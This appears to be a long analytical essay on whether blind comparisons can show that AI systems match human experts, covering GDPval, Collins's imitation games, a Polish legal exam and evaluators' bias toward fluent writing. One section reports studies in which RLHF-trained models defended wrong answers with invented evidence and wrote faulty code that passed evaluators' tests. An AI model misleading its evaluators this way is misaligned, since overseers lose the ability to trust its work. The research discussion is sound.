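Almost a quarter of the losses were due to taste or to error by the first evaluator. This is consistent with how often any two evaluators agreed, which was 71% of the time. But a 3% rate of catastrophes is high for a professional.

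The models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. They also did worse when they had to work out what the client wanted. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing. Real instructions are often closer to the short version.

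The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate varied by file type, from 48% on slides and 46% on PDFs to 14% on plain text. Claude's strength was layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Evaluators may have rewarded appearance, but the occupations that deliver plain text do different work from those that deliver slides, so the gap could also reflect differences in subject.

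### What a win rate saves

Someone deciding whether to use a system wants to know what a given win rate is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues worked this out for a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the job from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time the job takes a person, and *w* the model's win rate. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* 109 minutes, *H* 404 minutes and *w* 39%, which gives:

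4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but using it this way made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner working without it. If the win rate were 85% and everything else stayed the same, the job would take about 174 minutes, mostly spent on review.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises work that isn't good enough, which is probably untrue of professionals who disagree with each other 29% of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, the formula also leaves out the harm done by a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. In law or medicine, this harm could outweigh all the time saved.

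### From 48% to 85%

The figures above are for models from 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports a score of 84.9% for that model, counting wins and ties together. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

Counting ties makes less difference at this level. If GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, it lost only 15.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. If the grading stayed the same, the two scores suggest that professionals went from narrowly preferring their colleagues' work to rarely preferring it in well under a year. The tasks still came with full instructions, so the result applies only to jobs that do too.

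OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out. A test against human professionals is less informative once the professionals seldom win. *GDPval* anticipated this and suggested replacing the human side with a strong model. That would leave room for scores to keep improving, but the test would no longer compare AI with people.

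### A course the humans won

Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025), two mathematicians who teach at Bahrain Polytechnic, got a different result in *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* They prepared a first-year syllabus, a set of slides on limits, a midterm exam and answers to 16 questions their students had asked, and had GPT-4o produce the same materials. About 30 people, mostly mathematics teachers and graduate students, compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

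| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to students | Human answers preferred on 12 of 16 questions, AI on 1 |
| Slides | 59% preferred the human set, 31% the AI set |
| Exam | 55% preferred the human exam, 45% the AI exam |
| Syllabus | AI ahead on 9 of 12 criteria, but 48% preferred each overall |

The respondents thought GPT-4o's answers were short and abstract, and better suited to a strong student than to a confused one. Some just restated a definition. The human answers addressed why the student was confused. This is nearly the opposite of the contract law experiment, in which the AI systems gave the fuller answers.

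Different conditions explain much of the reversal. The contracts professors had to answer in a hurry, while Alsayyad and Kadhem answered questions they had met in their own classrooms and spent about twelve hours on the slides alone. They deliberately gave GPT-4o ordinary requests because most teachers use it that way, whereas the law researchers gave their systems detailed instructions.

The design is weaker than that of the other experiments. The researchers supplied the human answers themselves, many respondents were people they knew, and the human version was always labelled A and the AI version B. A respondent who recognised one answer would therefore have known the source of all the others. GPT-4o was also no longer a leading model. It won 12.5% of comparisons in *GDPval*, so it would have been surprising if it had beaten two experienced teachers who were trying hard. Although the other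 results strongly favour AI, this experiment does show that a blind panel of specialists won't choose AI just because it is fluent.

### What carries over between fields

Set side by side, the preference tests differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| Experiment | Conditions for the human side | Evaluators | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics plans | One page on their own research topic | Senior physicists | Neither |
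| AMIE | Timed chat in an unfamiliar format | Specialist doctors, actors | AI |
| Couples' problems | A short written reply | Lay people | AI |
| *GDPval*, 2025 models | A full job from their own occupation | Professionals in that occupation | Human, narrowly |
| Mathematics answers | Questions from their own students | Mostly mathematics teachers | Human |

People did best when they worked on something they knew well and in their usual way, and worst when the format was unfamiliar or the reply had to be short. This is only a suspicion, because it rests on five experiments that used several models, but organisers could easily test it by giving a second group of specialists better conditions.

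The findings are more consistent about what the machines got wrong. The physicists gave AI plans their lowest marks for feasibility and timelines. GPT-5 did poorly when the instructions left out the context, and GPT-4o misjudged what a first-year student would understand. These were all failures to identify what a particular situation required, rather than failures of knowledge. The eviction test could reveal such failures through its missing facts and follow-up.

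Some specialists are much better than others at spotting the machine. The physicists scored from 59% to 88% on the same plans, and admissions readers in two branches of health care scored from 56% to 99% on the same kind of statement. A test with only three evaluators could therefore find either that specialists can spot the machine or that they can't.

Model date probably matters more than any of this, but it affects preference and identification tests differently. The preference results from 2025 are already out of date, and if *GDPval* is any guide, newer models would mostly do better. Identification results show no such trend. Developers have reasons to improve a model's work but few to make it look like a human specialist's, so a newer system could well win more comparisons and be just as easy to recognise.

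## Can someone pass as an expert without being able to do the work?

In allowing for jargon, Feigenbaum assumes that people who can talk like specialists can also do the work. The sociologist Harry Collins is a counterexample. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In a blind test reported in 2006, physicists in the field could not tell his answers from a fellow physicist's, although he couldn't do the calculations, build the equipment or contribute to the papers.

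### Two kinds of expertise

Collins and Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist at Cardiff University, call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is mastery of the language people use to discuss that work, and acquiring it takes years of conversation with them. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans point out that contributory experts normally have interactional expertise too. They call someone who has only the language a "special interactional expert", and their examples include high-level journalists and sports coaches who never played.

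The idea came partly from a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer could not be intelligent without a body. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins responded by distinguishing the group from the individual. A group would have no language for tennis if none of its members played, but one person could learn to understand the game by talking to players.

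Collins and Evans also defend a stronger claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, someone with the fullest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert "in any test involving language alone". They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If it is right, even unlimited questioning could not show that a respondent can do the work.

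### Seven questions by email

*Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins 2016) describes the first test. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a fellow physicist in the field, through an intermediary who concealed their addresses. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

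The rules helped him because they banned mathematical questions, which would have exposed him at once. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his PhD. The organisers also edited out obvious signs of style, and the evaluators had to concentrate on substance. All nine evaluators read the same two sets of answers, so weak answers from the one real physicist could have misled the whole panel.

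### Eight more questions and a wider field

By 2015 Collins was attending only about one physics meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. Collins (2017), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports a larger test with eight new questions, including these:

- Two identical pairs of neutron stars merge one second apart. Can matched filtering, which searches the data for the shape of an expected signal, separate the two?
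- How would making a detector's laser ten times as powerful change its sensitivity at different frequencies?
- Detectors run for five years, during which there are a supernova in our galaxy and 200 short gamma-ray bursts, but find nothing. What does that imply?

Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's research. The evaluators marked the 72 answers, in random order, from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), so each person's eight answers could score at most 32. The evaluators did not guess who had written each answer.

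| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the research | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six points above the astronomers. The astronomers, though working scientists, scored barely higher than the social scientists. A high score therefore indicated familiarity with this one specialty, which general scientific ability could not replace.

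The evaluators' expertise also affected the scores. The specialists rated their colleagues eight points above the astronomers. Social scientists who knew the research put the gap at four points, and the other social scientists put it at only two. That last group gave Collins a higher mark than it gave the real specialists.

One person answering eight questions is too little evidence to show that Collins matched the physicists. Two physicists from another university, working in different specialties, later also marked the answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins only 19, a gap no other evaluator had found. This puzzled Collins, who suspected that style had played a part.

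Collins also found a mistake of his own. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, whose gravity then pulls on the detector's mirrors, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but specialists had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A lawyer who has not heard about last year's ruling on emailed notice would make the same kind of mistake and sound just as authoritative.

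### Colour, pitch and sight

If immersion in talk explains Collins's success, people should be better able to pass as members of a group when they have heard more of its talk. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who see colours and talk about them. Few people have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, so everyone else rarely hears them discuss it. Collins and his colleagues therefore expected colour-blind people to pass as people with normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch to have more trouble passing as people who have it.

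Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins as saying that inquirers could not distinguish colour-blind people from those who see colours. Collins presents this experiment and one on pitch as fitting the prediction, but gives no figures for either. He reports that in a similar experiment on sight, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

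These experiments were small, but the sighted people's failure shows that the inquirers could catch an impostor, which makes the blind people's success more convincing. Collins and Evans had expected to find that the strong interactional hypothesis fails for the blind, and were surprised when it did not.

A colour-blind person who passes the test in conversation still can't tell a red wire from a green one. The inquirer could discover this in seconds by holding up two wires, but perhaps never by asking about them. Similarly, a reporter who has covered the courts for twenty years might explain convincingly how to defend an eviction case without being able to defend one. Passing a conversational test would not show that the reporter, or an AI system, could do the work.

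### Did Collins fool the physicists?

Nature reported the first test under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects that it was not a hoax, because he passed by understanding the physics. If he is right, the test correctly detected real knowledge.

Collins's view is supported by an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Collins doubted that LIGO's scientists knew enough about noise to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up that puts more light into the instrument and that the big detectors would need. It had not. He then asked whether some noise might depend on the set-up. Barish said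 "Of course," but considered this a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

Collins had taken his side of the argument from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but a memorised answer would not have been enough, because he still had to find the right question in response to a strong reply. Turing's *viva voce* examiner looks for this kind of understanding, and it is useful. Collins observed that committees deciding technical questions, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, discuss the results of calculations and experiments but don't perform them.

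Passing as a physicist is a different ability from doing physics. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, objects to the test's ban on mathematics. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the job. Collins later asked physicists how much mathematics they had used when they last read a paper. According to the abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, he concluded that mathematics is central to physics but that not every physicist has to be good at it. That may be true of following an argument, but checking the calculations still takes someone who can do the mathematics.

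The review also argues that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than an interactional expert would. The astronomers' low scores count against this but don't settle it, because a referee can spend days on a paper and redo its mathematics, and the eight questions did not test that.

Collins's understanding was therefore real, but it qualified him only to discuss and assess the work, not to carry it out. The difference seldom matters in practice for people, because learning to talk like an expert usually involves training as one. Collins needed about a decade of intense contact to learn to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist, and nearly everyone else who can do so has trained as one. Language models learn to talk like experts from text, without an apprenticeship, so their fluency is weaker evidence than a person's that they can do the rest of the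 job.

### How much of law is language?

In experimental physics, describing the work is very different from doing it, because someone who can describe a detector may not be able to build one. The difference is often smaller in law, where the writing can be the work itself. A lawyer who writes a good notice clause has produced part of a contract, and the briefs that Volokh's panel would read are also legal work.

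This creates a difficulty for the strong interactional hypothesis. Drafting a contract seems to be a test "involving language alone". If the hypothesis covers drafting, the court reporter could in principle draft as well as a lawyer, which would make the reporter a contributory expert in drafting. If it doesn't, some contributory expertise consists of using words. The second seems more likely, since people can discuss contracts intelligently for years and still write bad ones. An organiser who wants to know whether a system can draft should therefore ask it for a draft rather than an explanation of drafting.

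Lawyers and court judges also need interactional expertise in other people's fields. American Scientist gives the example of lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. The judges had to decide which kinds of science should contribute, from epidemiology to animal experiments, and they could do so without running an experiment themselves.

Much legal work, however, lies beyond the reach of a written question. Suppose the tenant who gave notice by email hires a lawyer when her landlord sues for April's rent:

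| Work | What it might involve here | Why a written question misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting facts | Finding out that the landlord answered her email with "Fine, thanks", which she didn't think worth mentioning | Whoever wrote the question has already chosen the facts |
| Negotiating | Persuading the landlord to accept half the rent | The other side can bluff, refuse or walk away |
| Managing the client's risk | Deciding whether a month's rent is worth a court case and a bad reference | The answer depends on what she can afford and how much worry she can stand |
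| Questioning a witness | Getting the landlord to admit in court that he read the email | Each question depends on the last answer, and a bad one can't be taken back |
| Running the case | Saving the emails and filing the defence on time | The work lasts for months |

Almost all of this is also done in words. Unlike a written answer, though, it involves other people who respond, and the lawyer has to act on their responses while the client bears the consequences. A system that gives excellent advice on negotiation may still concede too early when a landlord threatens to walk out.

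Organisers can include some of these tasks in a blind test by using actors, as in the AMIE experiment. In the eviction test, for example, an actor could play a stubborn landlord. Months of responsibility for a case are harder to reproduce, so a pass is better evidence of skill in advice and drafting than of the ability to run a case.

### Do language models have interactional expertise?

In *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, published in Physics Today in 2015, Collins said that computers were bad at handling speech because they were not proper members of societies. A year later he called fluent computer speech "a distant dream". Language models have since become fluent, and he has revised his criticism.

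In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that language models come much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, because they absorb language instead of following rules that programmers extracted from experts. He believes that language can replace practice, so he cannot consistently object that the models have no bodies. He objects that they learn from the wrong conversations. They learn from the internet, where every opinion is available, whereas children learn what is true in a family and scientists learn it in small groups whose members trust one another and control who joins.

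Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of what a model might miss. Collins had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of detectors. The physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a type of argument against relativity that the field had stopped taking seriously. Physicists learn to make such judgements largely through conversations with one another, which models don't have access to. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model that joins the group and learns as Collins did, but like Collins, it would lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

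Law probably has unwritten knowledge of this kind. Housing lawyers may know that the local court never accepts a certain argument, even though no published ruling rejects it. A model trained on published rulings could recommend that argument, and evaluators from another city might not notice the mistake.

Collins and Thorne go further and argue that models fail when a question is truly new. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers counted considered that a survivor might prefer a goat.

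This is weak evidence. Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies, including two that gave a choice without a reason, but counted a model as having missed the point when it ignored the value of a goat. They also predicted that models would solve the puzzle once people had discussed it in print, so a later success would not count against them. Their general claim fits badly with Gemini's success on the contract law professors' hypotheticals.

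A more recent criticism by Collins, Evans, Thorne and Paul Newbury is easier to test. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026) classifies 13 kinds of failure. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) highlights one of the paper's ideas, the "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. The missing-fact questions in the eviction test would help reveal this tendency.

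Other sociologists have played the imitation game with models directly. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a 2025 test among rock climbers. The model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. According to Collins and Evans's theory, a person who had never climbed could learn to talk convincingly about both from climbers' conversation, so the model's interactional expertise was incomplete.

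Segersven and Henttonen then tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for it than English. Thirty-six people each questioned the model and another participant. In their final verdicts, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. They clearly found the task difficult, though with so few games their true success rate could be as high as about two-thirds.

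In 23 exchanges, participants took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only two. In earlier games between people, language had been the best clue for catching an outsider. Legal jargon may now be equally misleading, because an evaluator who can spot a layperson's slight misuse of "consideration" or "estoppel" won't be helped by that skill if the machine uses both words correctly.

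A model can also be better at doing the work than at passing as a member of the group. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, physicists usually recognised AI-written research plans but rated them as highly as their own colleagues' plans. Collins was in the opposite position, since he could talk like a physicist but could not write physics papers.

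## Do evaluators reward fluent writing over correct reasoning?

Collins understood the physics he wrote about, so the physicists who took his answers for a colleague's were responding to real knowledge. Evaluators might instead respond mainly to the writing. In a blind test they have to infer an author's competence from the text alone, which is sound if authors who write well about a problem have usually reasoned well about it too. But developers train language models partly on readers' approval, and a model can win approval and score higher in a preference test by making its answers look better without reasoning any better.

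The most useful evidence on whether evaluators reward fluent writing over correct reasoning comes from experiments in which someone also checked the answers for correctness. Without that check, a preference for well-written answers doesn't settle the question, because those answers may also be better reasoned.

### Polish, confidence and hidden errors

Length and polish can make an answer look thorough. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In the contract law experiment, length was the strongest predictor of which answer won, although a longer answer may have won because it covered an exception.

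Evaluators may also prefer the more polished of two answers of similar quality. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a person's and an AI system's notes on ableist language, but overall 43.9% preferred the AI system's notes and 23.4% the person's. The researchers attribute this preference to style and structure. However, participants also favoured the AI system's suggested corrections in six of seven surveys, so content may have influenced them too.

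A confident tone can discourage readers from checking. "You owe nothing" sounds more expert than "You probably owe nothing, but the courts have not decided whether email counts", even when the second is better advice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. But the contract law professors showed no significant preference for confident answers, so this effect may be weaker among experts.

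Some errors take too long to find. An evaluator may know that the tenant's case depends on recent rulings but have no time to look for one. The contract law professors worked too fast to look anything up. Evaluators this rushed will miss errors even if they don't care about style, and making the answers look alike won't prevent that.

### The Polish judgments

The main legal example is an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, also translated as the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates need a law degree, a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model.

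The exam has a 50-question multiple-choice test, a written judgment and an interview, but the researchers left out the interview. They built software that searched statutes, commentary and past rulings for the models, while human candidates had to rely on memory. The models took the exam after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits. They had one attempt, and the researchers did not correct their work.

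In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude reached a request limit and answered only 30 questions in time, 20 of them correctly. The committee had expected scores above 90%.

For the written judgment, the models had to decide an appeal by a company whose bid a public buyer had rejected. One of the company's documents was incomplete, but according to the answer key, the buyer should have asked for the missing information. Candidates had two hours and needed at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The official committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three also made fundamental errors, which would have disqualified them at any score.

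Every model scored zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, citing articles that did not exist or did not apply. GPT-4.1 also relied on irrelevant rulings and invented a problem that wasn't in the case. Claude reached a largely correct decision but gave contradictory reasons for it, which the researchers would have missed if they had checked only who won.

Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, even to the committee. This seems to apply mainly to GPT-4.1, since the committee found Bielik's text too terse to follow. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Even the style seemed better at first than on a closer reading, after which the committee gave GPT-4.1 only seven of the ten points for language and found its legal terms imprecise.

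Nobody recorded what marks the committee would have given at first glance, so the exam does not measure how many points the writing was worth. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments. The researchers had planned a blind, Turing-style assessment, but they could not disclose the questions before the recruitment results came out. Knowing that the judgments came from AI may have lowered the marks, but prejudice probably doesn't explain a zero when a model has cited articles that don't exist. The models date from spring 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Even so, the committee changed its mind about the work, which it would have overrated if it had stopped after a quick look.

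### An AI evaluator with the model answer

Karp and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to mark the judgments. They gave it the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
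| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments. It agreed with the committee that Bielik's was the worst, but it ranked Claude's first, and its totals spanned five points while the committee's spanned 29. Its marks were close to the committee's for the language of GPT-4.1's and Claude's judgments, and furthest from them on the law. The marks for one criterion are only loosely comparable, because it is called logical flow in the results but described in GPT-4o's instructions as the precision and enforceability of the ruling.

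GPT-4o was given the correct analysis but apparently didn't compare the judgments with it closely enough. Newer AI evaluators may be better at this. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini's grades for German legal answers matched human reviewers' fairly well. Still, Karp's results show that an organiser should test an AI evaluator on fluent answers with serious legal errors before trusting its marks.

### Approval without accuracy

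Experiments outside law separate persuasion from correctness more clearly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers to imitate it. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Yet on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitators were no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. One of their answers, about two machine-learning methods, followed the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely inaccurate. The broad training had taught the models ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. When the researchers instead trained a model on 6,000 factual questions and answers, its factual accuracy improved.

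The crowd workers were not specialists, and Gudibande and colleagues removed the programming prompts because the workers could not review them reliably. So the experiment shows that fluent imitation can mislead lay evaluators, but not that a housing lawyer would make the same mistake about housing law.

Wen and colleagues studied a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The study used two tasks. In one, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a language model had chosen the right answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. For the programming task, the researchers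 replaced the reward model with two simple software tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

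Correctness barely changed after training, but the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators still made an effort. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task.

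Part of this result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that Wen's team had cut the passages very short during training. About 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way can learn to write convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

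Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with general user preferences, using whole passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does not overturn the finding about the evaluators. Those evaluators had the full passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

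A more recent experiment fits this pattern. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students assessed several chatbots' answers to problems about digital circuits. On seven questions, none of the answers matched the official solutions, but students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. The researchers attribute this to the chatbots' plausible explanations. Asking students which model was correct may also have contributed, because it suggests that one of them was.

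### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Experts can overrate a proposal before anyone knows whether it will work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote research ideas or reviewed them blind, and the reviewers judged AI-generated ideas more novel than human ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from that experiment, assigned to them at random within their preferred topics. Each project took 103 hours on average, and 58 specialists reviewed the results blind.

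| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but the difference between the finished projects was not significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The proposal scores were also poor predictors of the project scores, which is more important for test designers.

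A badly written proposal can hide the same flaws, so good writing isn't necessarily the cause. Similarly, experienced lawyers might admire a plan for defending the tenant that then fails at the hearing because the landlord has an answer nobody anticipated. A blind comparison of written plans would miss this, however carefully the evaluators read them.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

Polished delivery can also help human experts, or people who pretend to be experts. In 1970, a professional actor posing as "Dr. Fox" gave psychologists and psychiatrists a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", according to EdCentral's *The Dr Fox Effect*. Knight (1977) reports in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the experimenters, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, suspected that an impressive enough lecture could convince experienced students that they had learned something, even if its content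 was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

Naftulin and his colleagues concluded in 1973 that the Doctor Fox lecture had deceived its listeners into believing they had learned something. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, repeated the experiment with the original video and rejected that conclusion. An audience can enjoy a lecture without believing that it has learned much, so good ratings are weak evidence that the listeners were deceived, but the ratings are still a poor measure of how much the lecturer knew.

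The audience members were also experts in the wrong field, since psychiatrists don't need to know game theory. Nyarko was similarly judging work outside his expertise when he approved of the venture-financing documents that a specialist rejected.

In a blind test, a preference for fluent writing can favour either side, because a lawyer who writes well will get more credit than an equally competent colleague who writes badly. It favours the machine only if the machine's writing is further ahead of its reasoning than the lawyers' writing is of theirs. That was true of the imitation models in Gudibande's study, but organisers can't assume it of every system.

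### Good writing as legal skill

Lawyers can reply that clear structure and emphasis on the right points are part of competence. A letter that opens with the filing deadline is more useful to a tenant than one that mentions it on the third page. Volokh went further and made persuasion the criterion for judging briefs.

The Polish marking scheme supports a modest version of this reply. It gives 10 points for language and 20 for constructing the judgment properly, but a candidate who earned only those 30 points would fail. Because the scheme marks each criterion separately, readers can see that the committee gave GPT-4.1 18 points for construction and none for legal provisions.

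In a preference test, evaluators make one overall choice. They decide how much the writing should count, and the organisers can't tell afterwards what they decided. Scoring each quality separately would help, but only if the evaluators can assess each one. *Style Over Substance* found that separate scores made AI evaluators better at taking factual accuracy into account but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. A legal test could ask for a preference but also fail any answer with a serious legal error, as the Polish exam does, so that style would count only among the answers that pass.

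### Adjusting the score for style

Researchers can also estimate how much style affects the votes and subtract it. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, did this in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, report that its ranking changed when they controlled for length and formatting. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

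probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b* + *γd*))

As before, *a* and *b* are the participants' strengths. In the new term, *d* is the difference in style, such as how much longer A's answer is, and *γ* is the estimated effect of that difference on the vote. Suppose an AI system beats a lawyer 70% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.85 inside the brackets. If its answers are always one unit longer and *γ* is 0.4, the difference in strength is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, and the model predicts that the system would win 61% of the time with answers of equal length.

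Developers sometimes optimise for voters' tastes. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena but fell to fifth when the ranking controlled for style, according to The Decoder. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem, in which companies tested models on the site privately and reported scores selectively. Unequal access to the site's data also helped some of them fit their models to the ranking.

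The adjustment covers only the features that researchers measure, though they keep adding more. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Apt emphasis and graceful transitions would be difficult to measure.

Adjusting scores for style can also remove credit for substance. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may be correlated with a better answer, and length may be too. In the hypothetical example, the system's answers are always one unit longer than the lawyer's, so those comparisons alone can't show how much of its lead is due to length. The estimate of *γ* has to come from other comparisons in which the difference in length varies, and it may not apply to the system and the lawyer.

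Rewriting the answers in a common form avoids some of this guesswork. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions. Its organisers told the models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent. This removes bold type and bullet points but leaves much of the polish. When Zhao and colleagues analysed votes involving OpenAI's o3, one of the top models, they still listed precise terminology and clear organisation among o3's strengths.

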